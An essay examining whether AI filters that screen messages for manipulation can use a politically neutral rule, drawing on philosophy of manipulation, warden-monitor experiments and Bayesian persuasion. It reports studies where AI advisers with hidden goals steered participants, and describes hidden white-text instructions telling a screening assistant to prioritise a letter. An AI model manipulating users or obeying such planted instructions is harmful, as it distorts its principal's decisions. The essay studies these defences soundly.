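# Can a neutral rule separate manipulation from legitimate persuasion in AI filters?

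## What a protective filter does and what a neutral rule would be

A protective filter is an AI system that blocks, labels or explains messages to shield someone from manipulation. The person it serves is the principal, a term from law and economics for someone on whose behalf an agent acts. Detecting manipulation is harder than detecting fraud and junk, as ordinary spam filters do, because many of the messages come from legitimate senders who want to change the principal's mind. The filter needs a rule for distinguishing fair attempts from unfair ones.

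### The minister's inbox

Suppose an energy minister must decide whether an ageing nuclear plant stays open, and hundreds of letters arrive about it. An AI assistant reads each letter first and can pass it on unchanged, pass it on with a label ("the figures are accurate, but the letter leans heavily on fear"), or hold it back. The minister has time to read perhaps twenty letters and will probably never look at the ones the assistant holds back.

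Parts of this scene already exist. The UK Parliament has run a pilot in which some MPs use Microsoft Copilot to summarise reports and correspondence, PoliticsHome reported. One MP, Mike Reader, told the outlet that over 500 emails come in each week. Senders use AI too. About half the emails to one Labour MP's office now involve AI in some form, according to a Guardian story relayed in EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Correspondence Adds to UK Public Bodies' Workload*. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* reports that Chris Schmitz, Lewis Hammond and Alan Chan have counted 84 cases in 11 countries in which public bodies or credible observers attributed a surge in requests to public use of AI.

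None of this is evidence of manipulation. A resident who asks a chatbot to draft a planning objection is doing nothing wrong. But the volume of submissions pushes offices to screen them with software before staff read them, and someone has to decide what the software screens for.

### Why people want filters, and why the rule matters

The proposal to give individuals such filters is older than ChatGPT. Beth Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, listed several ways to keep persuasive AI from manipulating society. One was to build systems that can tell manipulative content from usefully informative content at scale, which individuals would use to filter what they read. A related suggestion was a browser extension that would rewrite text and video to remove the charisma but keep the ideas. Barnes warned that once powerful persuasive systems are everywhere, the people who control them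 could co-opt any attempt to check AI for truthfulness, so trustworthy filters had to come first. Barnes guessed that the danger from persuasive AI was perhaps ten times smaller than that from the more standard scenarios, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers never intended.

The evidence for the risk is now fairly strong in the laboratory but thin outside it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the experiments and concluded that AI-generated content can shift people's beliefs at least as well as non-expert humans can. In one study of trivia questions, people's beliefs about the right answer moved 17 percentage points after they talked with an AI system and 9 points after they talked with another person. The report found little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread outside the laboratory, or that it works better there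 than human manipulation. It suggests that persuasion may be harder there partly because getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it, and because people who hear several competing views are harder for any one source to move.

Neither reason is very reassuring for the minister. A minister's address is public, and an email costs nothing to send. The minister hears competing views only if the filter lets them through. A filter that holds back more letters from one camp than from the other removes some of the protection the minister had without it.

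Filters of this kind change what people decide. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 participants made decisions, such as which candidate to hire, while talking with an AI adviser. When the adviser had a hidden goal, it achieved it 65.4% of the time. That fell to 30.4% when a second AI model, the "warden", read the conversation and privately warned the participant. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that names and explains manipulative tactics during a conversation. Its 488 participants sought advice from an AI agent with a harmful hidden objective. Those without the interface moved 15.3 points towards that objective on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.3 points for those with it. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) reported more mixed results from an experiment with 150 people.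 Simple warnings at the moment of manipulation cut the rate at which participants followed steered recommendations from 71.7% to 53.7%, but three other designs made no significant difference.

In all three experiments, the researchers planted the manipulation themselves, so they knew where to expect it, but nobody has that information about a minister's mail.

A filter's mistakes also change decisions. When Wachowiak and colleagues ran their warden alongside honest advisers, participants made the appropriate decision 8.6 percentage points less often than without it. In one task, participants picked an investment fund with the stated aim of maximising returns. The warden sometimes presented an honest adviser's interest in the best expected return as possible manipulation, and it reinforced some participants' existing wish to avoid the worst case. Sensible people differ on how much risk to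 accept for a higher return. The warden's advice favoured one answer, although it was meant only to spot manipulation.

Results from Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that the principal might not notice if a filter were steering them. The warnings that changed behaviour did not make participants any better at spotting manipulation themselves, and in every group the median participant flagged none of the manipulative turns. People can apparently follow a filter's lead without judging for themselves whether it is right, which gives whoever sets the rule a way to influence what the principal believes.

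### Three kinds of rule

A process criterion judges a message by how it influences the reader, for example by exploiting a bias. The interface that Smith and colleagues built uses a list of 17 tactics, such as flattery, scarcity and appeals to authority, and groups them under emotional, cognitive and social pressure. Software cannot observe influence directly, so it has to look for manipulative cues, which are features of a text that it counts as signs of manipulation, such as false urgency or an appeal to guilt.

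A cue can mislead, because the same words may help a person in one case and exploit them in another. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, reported on a workshop of thirty experts in Valencia. They adopt a common set of definitions: coercion restricts a person's acceptable alternatives, persuasion appeals openly to their capacity for conscious deliberation, and manipulation covertly undermines their decision-making. They then describe an AI agent that tells someone to stand up. If the person's vital signs suggest a health risk, the prompt supports their interests. If the agent issues the same prompt mainly to satisfy an insurer's compliance requirement, it may be exploitative. A filter that checks only the wording cannot separate the two cases. Jenkins and colleagues conclude that current frameworks do not yet reliably distinguish helpful support,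 legitimate persuasion and manipulation in AI agents. Philosophers also disagree about what manipulation is.

A content criterion judges a message by what it says, such as whether it is false or extreme. Two examples are "label any letter that contains a false statistic" and "hold back any letter whose proposal lies far outside accepted policy". Neither requires a theory of the reader's mind, but each requires a reference point, which is a record of the facts for the first and a notion of accepted policy for the second.

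A counterfactual criterion judges a message by whether it moves the reader away from what they would conclude on good reflection. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, proposed a version for statements made by AI systems. A statement is manipulative if it tends to move the reader's choice further from the one they would endorse after seeing all the relevant publicly available information and having enough time to think it over. Because this test doesn't consider how a message influences the reader, a message that relies on a gut reaction can pass if it leads to a choice the reader would stand by later, while one made up entirely of true sentences can fail. Tarsney ties the standard to the reader's own reflection because a system that judged messages by what is rational or good would in practice promote the beliefs and values of its developers or regulators.

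That worry is about viewpoint judgments, which are decisions that can be made only by taking a side on the question the message is about. Someone who decides whether the nuclear plant is too dangerous to run is making a viewpoint judgment. But supporters and opponents of the plant can check the calendar and agree on whether a letter invents a deadline for the minister's reply, so deciding that doesn't require a viewpoint judgment.

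### Three senses of "neutral"

People who ask for a neutral rule may mean any of three things. A rule is neutral in wording if it names no side or position. It is neutral in application if it treats messages that use the same methods the same way, whichever side they favour. It is neutral in effect if it flags the same share of each side's messages.

The rule "Flag letters that appeal to fear" is worded neutrally, but it isn't applied neutrally if the detector catches appeals to fear of radiation and misses appeals to fear of blackouts.

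A rule can also be neutral in application but not in effect. Suppose that 100 letters urge the minister to close the plant and 60 of them appeal to fear, while 100 letters urge the minister to keep it open and 20 of them appeal to fear. A detector that flags every appeal to fear will flag 60 letters for closure and 20 against. The office could fix the imbalance with a quota of 20 flags per side, but then a letter that appeals to fear would have a one in three chance of being flagged if it supports closure and would be certain to be flagged if it opposes closure. A rule-writer has to choose which kind of neutrality to give up, unless the two sides use a method equally often.

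Neutrality in application is the easiest of the three to check from outside, with a flip test. The tester swaps the side that a message favours, keeps everything else the same, and sees whether the filter's verdict changes. If the filter puts a warning on a letter about a family fleeing a reactor accident, it should also put one on a letter that uses the same devices to describe a family freezing in a blackout.

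Tarsney holds that a legal requirement to use "defensive systems", which would attach context to AI-generated statements, would be desirable only with very strong assurances that their training was politically and ideologically neutral. Tarsney's example of such training uses feedback from a random sample of the population. This would stop a developer's staff from imposing their own politics, but it would not by itself make the filter neutral in any of the three senses. If most of the public feared radiation more than blackouts, the raters might well mark the two frightened families differently, and the filter would learn to do the same.

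### Four letters about one plant

Four invented letters show what the candidate rules have to cope with. All of them urge the minister to close the plant.

- Message A gives a false accident figure. It says that an accident at the plant killed forty people, when in fact nobody died.
- Message B gives only true figures, on the plant's accidents, leaks and repair costs. It omits the comparison with coal, which would supply the electricity instead and would cause more deaths in doing so.
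- Message C describes a real reactor accident, accurately and in vivid detail, and its writer chose the details in order to frighten.
- Message D argues calmly, cites its sources and answers objections. Its conclusion is that the country should abolish all large power plants, this one included.

The letters all argue for the same side, so a filter cannot sort them by position. A critic would object to a fact in Message A, to the method of Message C, and to how far Message D's conclusion lies from what most people accept. Message B is harder to judge, because every sentence in it would pass a fact-check and its tone is unremarkable, yet a minister who read nothing else would come away with a poor picture of the choice. Each letter could also have a twin that urges the minister to keep the plant open, using, say, a false figure about blackouts or a frightening account of a hospital without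 power. Any rule the office adopts has to deal with the twins as well.

### The dilemma

Process criteria, such as a rule against exploiting fear or inventing deadlines, seem neutral but are hard to apply. A minister's staff who disagree about the nuclear plant could all accept such a rule, because it requires no position on nuclear power. But to apply it, the assistant has to judge from the text alone how it will affect a reader, and perhaps why its writer chose those words. Bengio and colleagues note that the difficulty of defining manipulation hampers attempts to monitor AI systems for manipulative outputs.

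Content criteria seem practical because the assistant can compare the figure in Message A with an accident record and the proposal in Message D with current policy, but somebody has to choose the record and decide where accepted policy ends. In a dispute over nuclear power, those choices may already favour a side. Bengio and colleagues raise a similar problem with training AI models to be truthful, which requires developers to define truth, "a thorny concept".

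A counterfactual criterion seems to avoid both problems, since it depends only on what the minister would think after proper reflection. To apply it, the assistant needs some way of knowing what the minister would think before the minister has reflected.

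## Writing a rule about how a message works on its reader

A rule against manipulative methods needs a definition of manipulation, and philosophers have offered at least seven. They usually test a definition on everyday cases, such as those in Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026). Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans and has run out of arguments, might nag or charm her, make her feel guilty, threaten to sulk, heighten one of her fears, or lead her to doubt her own judgment. Most people would call most of these manipulation, so a good definition should cover most of them without also counting a job applicant's smart suit as manipulation.

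Someone must also be able to apply a filter's rule to a letter about a nuclear plant without first deciding whether the plant should close.

### Influence the reader doesn't notice

On one common view, manipulation bypasses the reader's reason, producing behaviour without any input from deliberation. The clearest example is subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, where "Drink Coke" flashes by too quickly for viewers to notice and they go and buy one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry warns that such methods almost certainly work far less well than their reputation suggests. The bigger problem is that the definition covers too little. When Irving nags Tonya, she notices, thinks about it, and may give in for the intelligible reason that she wants it to stop. A guilt trip also works through her deliberation. A rule that required a complete bypass would let through all of Irving's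 tactics.

Protective filters make possible a close counterpart to the subliminal advert. A sender can hide white text on a white page, instructing the AI assistant to put the letter at the top of the pile. The minister never sees the instruction, so can't weigh it. An office could ban this trick without taking a side on nuclear power, but the ban would cover few of the letters that worry people.

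Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) give a less demanding definition in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*. For them, manipulation is hidden influence, which means intentionally and covertly influencing another person's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying. In one of their examples, someone gets a partner to clean the house by falsely announcing a mother's visit. But the definition also covers methods that involve no false statement, such as hinting that everyone else has already decided, which plays on the wish to conform. It explains how manipulation differs from persuasion and coercion, which both work in the open, and why people feel played when they discover they were manipulated.

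Nagging and guilt trips are also a problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden, because they are hard to miss. Susser and colleagues reply that an overt guilt trip is usually a covert one that failed. Once Tonya sees what Irving is doing, she can take it into account like any other influence, so he has tried to manipulate her and failed. That may be right about some guilt trips, but it is less convincing about a teenager who nags for a new phone and never tried to hide anything. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds the case of house-hunters who know why the estate agent has filled the place with the smell of fresh cookies but are still influenced by it. Some philosophers, such as Radim Belohrad, answer that only the sender's purpose has to be hidden. This fits Iago, who poses as Othello's friend while planning to destroy him, but not the teenager, whose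 purpose is obvious.

A hidden-influence rule takes no side on the plant, but someone has to decide what must be hidden. If it is how the message was written, Klenk points out, any undeclared AI-generated text would count as manipulation. The office would have to flag every resident who asked a chatbot to tidy up a letter. If it is the psychological mechanism, the rule would flag almost everything, because readers can seldom say why an opening paragraph moved them. Klenk also objects on moral grounds that if influence stops being manipulation once its victim notices it, the natural remedy is to train victims to notice more, which shifts the burden from manipulators to their targets.

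### Influence that isn't rational

The philosopher Joseph Raz located the fault in how a person deliberates, writing that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". The reader may notice the influence and think about it, but something that isn't a reason has become part of their reasoning.

This covers the guilt trip and the nagging, but also much that few people would object to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of graphic smoking warnings, which needn't tell a smoker anything new. Someone who appeals to the Golden Rule asks a listener to imagine being on the receiving end, and often relies more on feeling than on fact. Even the smart suit is a non-rational influence, since it is poor evidence of what its wearer is like on an ordinary day.

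An obvious repair is to count relevant emotional information as part of rational thought. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), most of whom were at Google DeepMind, do this in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They define rationally persuasive AI output as output that provides relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. They concede that the two are hard to separate in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client's body.

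A letter can mix the two as easily as a coach can. But the word "relevant" is a deeper problem, because people who disagree about the plant will disagree about which emotions are relevant to it. An opponent of nuclear power may regard dread of radiation as relevant, while a supporter regards it as a bias that the letter exploits. Noggle makes the general point in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that once some emotional appeals count as rational, the definition has to say which ones, and that is close to the question it was meant to answer.

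### Trickery and pressure

Noggle's own 1996 account covers emotions directly. Noggle argues that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals, and that a manipulator tries to make someone else's fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and a pattern of attention if it focuses on something that matters less to the choice at hand. Iago is the model case because he leaves Othello with false beliefs, unwarranted suspicions and unjustified jealousy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups this with similar accounts under "trickery". Anne Barnhill adds that the result is typically bad for the manipulated person's own interests. Claudia Mills describes manipulation in terms of reasons instead of ideals, and says the manipulator knowingly presents bad reasons as good ones.

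Manipulation doesn't always involve a trick. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk imagines a husband, Mark, who tells his wife he will hurt himself unless she eats the food he has cooked. She needn't come to believe anything false, and her alarm is reasonable. Klenk also imagines a politician who wins an election by giving voters good arguments for protecting the environment, but doesn't care about it. The voters end up with sound beliefs for sound reasons. Klenk counts this as manipulation too, which is more debatable. The politician has deceived the voters about who they are electing, but a minister's office would not help the minister by screening out good arguments because their author was a cynic.

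Mark's threat fits an account that treats manipulation as pressure. In their 1986 work on medical consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King placed manipulation between persuasion and coercion. They describe a patient who takes a drug because the doctor will be upset otherwise. The doctor hasn't convinced the patient, who could still refuse, though refusing would be awkward. Nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail also count as pressure. Misdirection doesn't, because a person can mislead someone without making any choice more unpleasant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most writers who discuss pressure offer it as only one form of manipulation.

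A pressure rule can also fail by flagging legitimate political messages. A constituent who writes "keep the plant open and I'll vote against you" threatens the minister with a consequence, which is normal for a voter to do in a democracy. The rule therefore needs a list of the consequences that a sender may properly threaten.

Since some manipulators trick people and others pressure them, a rule could forbid both. In 1978, Joel Rudinow proposed a definition of this kind, in which manipulation works by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. Klenk objects that a definition made of several parts inherits the false positives of each. The parts also call for different remedies. A disclaimer may expose a trick, but it doesn't help someone who notices the pressure and gives way anyway. In more recent work (2025), Noggle tries to unite the two by defining manipulation as influencing people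 by inducing mistakes. On this account, a false belief or a misplaced fear is a mistake, and so is yielding to pressure, because it means acting against one's own better judgment.

### Influence that ignores reasons

Other philosophers start from how the influence relates to the reader's reasons. Moti Gorin defines manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, even if the reader reasons well. Massimo Renzo holds that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that the person does the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. These accounts can cover people like the cynical politician, who uses good arguments only because they happen to win votes.

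Klenk tests a similar view, on which people manipulate someone if they don't care whether the change they bring about is reasonable for that person. The counterexample is a marketer who puts up a poster that accurately describes the benefits of a new medicine. The marketer may not care whether each passer-by has good reason to take it, but isn't manipulating anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a broader worry that "reasons" may mean objective reasons, reasons as the person sees them, moral reasons or self-interested ones. This matters for the minister's letters because the two camps disagree about what reasons there are to close the plant.

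Klenk's own proposal focuses on whether the sender cares about revealing reasons to the reader. Klenk sets two conditions for fair influence: the sender would have chosen another method if this one hadn't revealed reasons, and the method does reveal them. A sender who breaks either condition manipulates. The first is broken by the cynical politician, who would have been just as willing to use empty slogans if they had won the votes. Revealing reasons means helping people act on reasons they themselves recognise, and Klenk allows that a picture or a display of emotion can do this as well as an argument can.

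The strongest support for this account comes from manipulation that nobody planned. Klenk describes a website owner whose tool tests several page designs on visitors and automatically installs the one that sells most. That design may trap or mislead customers. The owner never meant to trick anyone, but didn't care how the sales came about.

The conditions also apply to some people who seem innocent. Read literally, the second one labels an earnest resident manipulative if their letter is too muddled to reveal a reason to anybody. Klenk acknowledges a risk that all generative AI will count as manipulative, since such systems may be inherently indifferent to reasons. A rule with that result couldn't distinguish a chatbot's fair letter from its unfair one.

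### Whose standards decide whether a fear is excessive

These accounts leave the rule-writer with a problem that runs as follows.

1. Some appeals to emotion are legitimate. Otherwise graphic warnings about smoking would be manipulation.
2. The rule therefore has to pick out appeals that produce a faulty emotion, meaning one that doesn't fit the facts.
3. "Faulty" needs a standard, which can be the sender's, the reader's or an objective one.
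4. The sender's standards require no view on the plant, but they require knowledge of what the sender thinks.
5. Objective standards require no knowledge of the sender, but they require a view on what is true and what matters.

Noggle's 1996 account and Mills's account both use the sender's standards. Keith Dowding's proposed conditions for fair persuasion in a democracy have the same effect, because they rule out appeals to reasons that the persuader doesn't accept and to emotions that the persuader doesn't share. Klenk sees two attractions in using the sender's standards: it matches how people think about lying, which depends on what the liar takes to be true, and it avoids the need to establish objective norms for belief and emotion.

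Suppose two people send the minister Message C, the frightening and accurate account of a real reactor accident, word for word. One is a campaigner who has feared the plant for years. The other is a consultant for a gas company who thinks the plant is perfectly safe. By the senders' own standards, the campaigner is passing on a fear that fits the facts, and the consultant is manipulating. This test is truly neutral, because supporters and opponents of the plant could agree on both verdicts if they knew what each sender believed. But the assistant receives two identical letters and can't tell from the text which sender is sincere.

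Klenk thinks this difficulty is general and doubts that anyone could reliably identify manipulation from the words alone. The sentence "you promised to give it to me!" may be part of a guilt trip or an innocent conversation, depending on why the speaker says it. An assistant can sometimes look beyond the letter, and might find that the consultant told investors last month that the plant was safe. But most letters come from private people who have left no such record.

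Asking senders about their intentions wouldn't settle whether their messages are manipulative, even if they all answered honestly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. She seems to be trying to make them feel guilty, though she doesn't consciously intend to. Marcia Baron argues that recklessness about one's methods can be enough for manipulation, and that people can manipulate without knowing it.

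The sender's standards also excuse anyone who is sincere. A writer who believes wild things about the plant and sincerely thinks the minister should be terrified isn't manipulating by those standards, however badly the letter distorts the minister's judgment. Jason Hanna favours objective standards, which would count this writer as manipulative. Barnhill suspects that ordinary usage is inconsistent on the question.

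Objective standards have the practical advantage that an assistant can try to apply them to the text. Message C describes a real and terrible accident, so horror at that accident is apt. But the writer wants the minister to fear this plant, and that fear is apt only if this plant is dangerous. To judge that, the assistant would have to estimate how likely a similar accident is here, decide how much weight to give a small chance of a very large disaster, and compare the result with the dangers of doing without the plant. Engineers can help with the likelihood, but they have no special authority on the weight. To say whether the fear was excessive, the assistant would therefore have to settle much of what the minister has to decide.

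In the flip test, an assistant that considers the plant safe and the electricity grid fragile will flag Message C but pass its twin about a hospital without power. The rule therefore isn't neutral in application, even if defenders of objective standards are right that the assistant made no error because only one of the two fears fits the facts.

Guilt works the same way. Noggle remarks in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that making Tonya feel guilty may not be manipulative if she is planning something seriously immoral. By that reasoning, a letter shaming the minister for leaving nuclear waste to future generations is manipulative only if the minister has nothing to be ashamed of. A rule about attention raises the same dispute, because the two camps disagree about what a fair letter would dwell on.

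Klenk's account has the same problem. It depends on the sender's motives, which the assistant can't see, so Klenk suggests comparing the message with the one the sender would have written if the aim had been to reveal reasons. A large difference would be evidence that the sender was indifferent to revealing them. For Message C, a supporter of the plant will say that a fair letter would have opened with the odds of an accident. An opponent will say that nobody grasps what an evacuation is like from a number, so the vivid details reveal a reason that the odds conceal. Someone has to decide which of them is right before the comparison can be made.

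### When the sender is an AI system

The sender's standards are even harder to apply when no person chose the words. Imagine a campaign group's software writes a thousand versions of a letter, sends them to different officials and keeps the versions that get results. After a month, every version it has kept opens by describing a dying child. Nobody at the group chose that opening to frighten officials, and most of the staff may never have read the letters.

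*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems (2023)* concentrates on manipulation without explicit human intent. It notes that developers often train AI systems to imitate human data, from which a system may learn manipulative behaviour that its designers never wanted. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, points out that even a system with a benign purpose, such as healthier living, may pursue it by manipulative means.

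Few people who want a filter would accept the response that manipulation requires intent and that the software therefore doesn't manipulate. Under that definition, the minister's office would have a rule that covered a frightening letter from a calculating consultant but not the same letter from a program that had found by trial and error that fright works.

Another response is to drop intent and look only at how the influence operates. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, a post by philosophers developing such a view, describes a case that makes this difficult. Someone triggers a sudden desire in a man called Daniel to get drunk and relive a past relationship. The desire bypasses his rational decision-making, yet the other person hasn't manipulated him. An account without intent has to count the algorithm as manipulative but not the person in Daniel's case. The philosophers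 are optimistic that a revised account can do this.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several compromises between these positions. Some philosophers say that machines manipulate in a looser sense, or that they exert "manipulation-like" influence. Others look for carelessness, either in how the system operates or in designers who failed to make sure it would avoid manipulative methods. Klenk suggests looking at the system's function. On this view, a video site's "watch next" button is manipulative if its function is to keep people watching rather than to show them a reason to watch, whatever anybody intended.

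Function is a promising substitute for intent because people can investigate it. The operator of an AI agent often writes its goal in its instructions, as the researchers did for the AI advisers with hidden goals in the warden experiment. Someone with access to the system can also rerun it under different conditions. If it frightens readers when fear works and switches to flattery when flattery works better, it is choosing methods for their effect. Nobody can rerun a human letter-writer in this way. But the minister's assistant can't run this test on an AI system either with only the letter.

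### Using the reader's own standards

The minister's own standards seem to offer a solution. The assistant would ask whether the fear that Message C provokes is out of proportion by those standards, so it wouldn't have to read the sender's mind or take its own view of nuclear power. Klenk's idea of revealing reasons already tends toward this approach, because it makes what counts as fair influence depend partly on the recipient.

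Suppose the minister has said that a one-in-a-million yearly risk isn't worth losing sleep over, and accepts the regulator's estimate that this plant is safer than that. The assistant can then note that Message C is written to arouse more fear than the minister thinks the risk deserves. In doing so, it relies on the minister's viewpoint and makes no viewpoint judgment of its own.

But the campaigner may be writing to change the minister's attitude to small risks of large disasters. If the assistant judges the letter by the minister's existing attitude, the letter fails because it challenges that attitude. A minister who already leans towards nuclear power would see more warnings on letters for closure, and one who leans the other way would see more on letters against closure. The assistant would flag Golden Rule appeals especially often, because people make them to change what a listener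 feels.

In an extreme case from Klenk, Bart's views about whom to trust let him take in only information that favours one presidential candidate. Ample evidence favours the other, and Kelly wins Bart over to that candidate by appealing to his enthusiasm for donkeys, the party's emblem. Klenk offers the case as a difficulty for the trickery account and isn't sure that Kelly has manipulated Bart. Any way of bringing Bart to the better-supported choice looks like a trick by his initial standards, so a filter that enforced them would preserve his error.

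An assistant could instead use the standards that the minister would hold after reflection, but this makes the rule a counterfactual criterion, and the assistant would have to work out what the minister would think. A more modest option is to separate the minister's preferences about methods from the minister's views on nuclear power. A minister can say, without mentioning the plant, "I decide badly when I'm frightened, so tell me when a letter is trying to frighten me." The assistant can honour that request for both Message C and the letter about the hospital without deciding whether either fear is justified. But it will also mark letters whose fear is entirely warranted, so the mark can't mean "this is manipulation".

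### Recognising manipulation without a definition

A rule-writer may not need a definition. People recognise many things they can't define, and some philosophers think manipulation is one of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Felicia Ackerman considers the term vague in that it is connected with deception, pressure, appeals to non-rational impulses and several other features, none of which is necessary or sufficient. In his 2025 book, Shlomo Cohen similarly argues that an influence is more manipulative the more closely it resembles the clearest cases, in which one person operates another like a machine. The relevant features include getting into the target's head, exploiting psychological weaknesses, lack of transparency, unwanted effects, and departure from what people would expect in the situation.

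This describes everyday judgment well, and it avoids the problem of a definition that doesn't count nagging as manipulation. An assistant could look for the features and add them up. But judging several of them requires the same standards as before. For example, whether Message C exploits a weakness or speaks to a reasonable concern depends on whether the minister is right to be afraid. Cohen also holds that no clear boundary separates manipulation from other influence, so someone would have to choose the score at which a warning appears.

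People are also unreliable at recognizing manipulation. Klenk notes that they have a questionable record of detecting it, and that their judgments about it sometimes differ strikingly from the accounts philosophers defend. Participants in the *AI Watchdog* experiment were poor at detecting it too.

A worse possibility is that people infer manipulation from a conclusion they dislike. In their book *Phishing for Phools*, the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller described various sales practices as manipulative. Sarah Skwire objected that they had reasoned backwards, seeing consumers make choices that seemed irrational to them and assuming that somebody must have manipulated those consumers. She called this contempt for the decisions of poorer people. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle takes no side on whether her charge is fair, but he warns that people aren't victims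 just because they choose differently from us. An assistant whose designers think it foolish to close nuclear plants could easily infer that a minister who is starting to favour closure has been manipulated.

Barnhill's more practical advice is to worry less about the word "manipulation", identify the specific feature of an influence that prompts the complaint, and then ask whether influence with that feature is objectionable. Cass Sunstein makes a related argument about law, where an approximate definition that covers the worst forms of manipulation may be enough. For a filter, this means taking tactics one at a time and asking what someone would need to know to judge each.

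### Tactics that need no view on the issue

Some tactics are faulty because of what the sender says or does about the exchange itself: who is writing, when a reply is due, or what will happen to a reader who refuses. The answers to these questions don't depend on facts about nuclear power, so the two camps can agree on them.

False urgency is one such tactic if it concerns procedure, such as an invented deadline for a reply. A letter warning that the reactor vessel will crack before winter also creates urgency, but calling that urgency false means making a claim about the plant. The rule should cover only invented deadlines, because "flag messages that create urgency" would also flag the reactor warning.

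Impersonation is easier. Klenk mentions scammers who pose as a relative in distress and ask for money. Similarly, the minister might receive a letter that falsely claims to come from the nuclear regulator, or a hundred letters that a lobbying firm has signed with the names of residents who never saw them. The assistant can check an address or contact a supposed signatory. If the residents agreed to sign, the firm has written their letters but hasn't impersonated anyone.

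Threats usually appear in the text. "Close the plant or I'll publish your medical records" is blackmail whether or not the plant is safe, and it would still be blackmail if it demanded that the plant stay open. Emotional blackmail like Mark's is also in this category. The office has to list the threats it permits before the letters arrive, and should include threats to vote against someone, protest lawfully or criticise them publicly. Even then, it needs to watch for opposing sides that favour different threats. If the plant's workers threaten to strike over closure and activists threaten to block the gates, a list that permits strikes and forbids blockades will flag only the activists, even though it mentions neither side. There may be good legal grounds for treating the two threats differently, but the office should know that the list affects one side more.

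The same approach covers hidden instructions to the assistant. It also covers nagging to some extent, because software can count how many times one person has written. It doesn't cover guilt or fear, and it doesn't settle every item on a typical list of manipulative tactics. For instance, an appeal to authority is fair if the authority knows the subject and the point is relevant, but people may dispute both.

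None of the four letters about the plant contains an invented deadline, a false identity or a threat. Under a process criterion limited to such tactics, the assistant would deliver all four to the minister unmarked, including Message C. If the minister has asked for warnings about fear, the assistant can add that Message C relies on a vivid account of an accident, as long as it says the equivalent about the hospital letter and does not call either fear excessive.

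## Testing the rule on messages that say only true things

A rule that blocks only invented deadlines, false identities and threats would allow Message B, whose figures are all true but which leaves out the deaths from coal. If the message is unfair, it is because of the facts the writer chose to include. Economists have modeled how much someone can influence others just by choosing which facts to present.

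### A prosecutor who reports honestly

The model comes from "Bayesian Persuasion", a 2011 paper by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow. A judge must convict or acquit a defendant and wants to get the verdict right. Before seeing any evidence, the judge puts the chance of guilt at 30%, and will convict if the evidence raises that chance to 50% or more. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor can choose any investigation but must report the result honestly, and the judge knows how the investigation works.

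Take 100 such defendants, 30 of them guilty. With no investigation the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. With a perfect investigation the judge convicts the 30 who are guilty. The prosecutor can get more convictions by choosing an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and also 3 in 7 of the innocent ones, which makes 30 guilty people and 30 innocent people. For anyone the investigation incriminates, Bayes' rule gives the chance of guilt as

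(0.3 × 1) ÷ (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5

which is just enough to convict. The judge convicts 60 people while knowing that only about 30 of the 100 are guilty, and makes no mistake in reasoning.

The prosecutor can't get more than 60 convictions. If the investigation incriminated 31 innocent people along with the 30 guilty, each would have a 30 in 61 chance of being guilty, slightly under half, and the judge would acquit them all. The prosecutor also can't change the judge's average belief, which is still 30%, because 60 defendants now have a 50% chance of guilt and the other 40 have none. The prosecutor controls only how the investigation spreads suspicion among the defendants, and gets the most convictions by making as many of them as possible seem just likely enough to be guilty for the judge to convict.

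### Whether the prosecutor manipulates the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), a short introduction that shares the paper's title, describes the subject as "the use of information to control the belief of rational beings". That sounds like manipulation, and arguably is. The prosecutor passed over an investigation that would have told the judge everything and chose this one for the number of convictions it would produce. The prosecutor therefore fails Klenk's test of whether a sender cares about revealing reasons.

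But the prosecutor hid nothing, and the judge had no bias to exploit. The judge is also no worse off. Without an investigation, the judge acquits all 100 defendants and is right about 70 of them. With it, the judge is right about 30 of the 60 convictions and all 40 acquittals, which is 70 again. This count gives wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equal weight, as a judge who convicts at a 50% probability of guilt must. The 30 innocent people convicted are worse off, because they would have been acquitted without the investigation.

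This defence works only because the judge knows how the investigation was designed. A judge who wrongly believed that the investigation cleared every innocent person would convict anyone it incriminated. The prosecutor could then choose an investigation that incriminates everybody and win 100 convictions, 70 of them wrongful, while reporting each result honestly.

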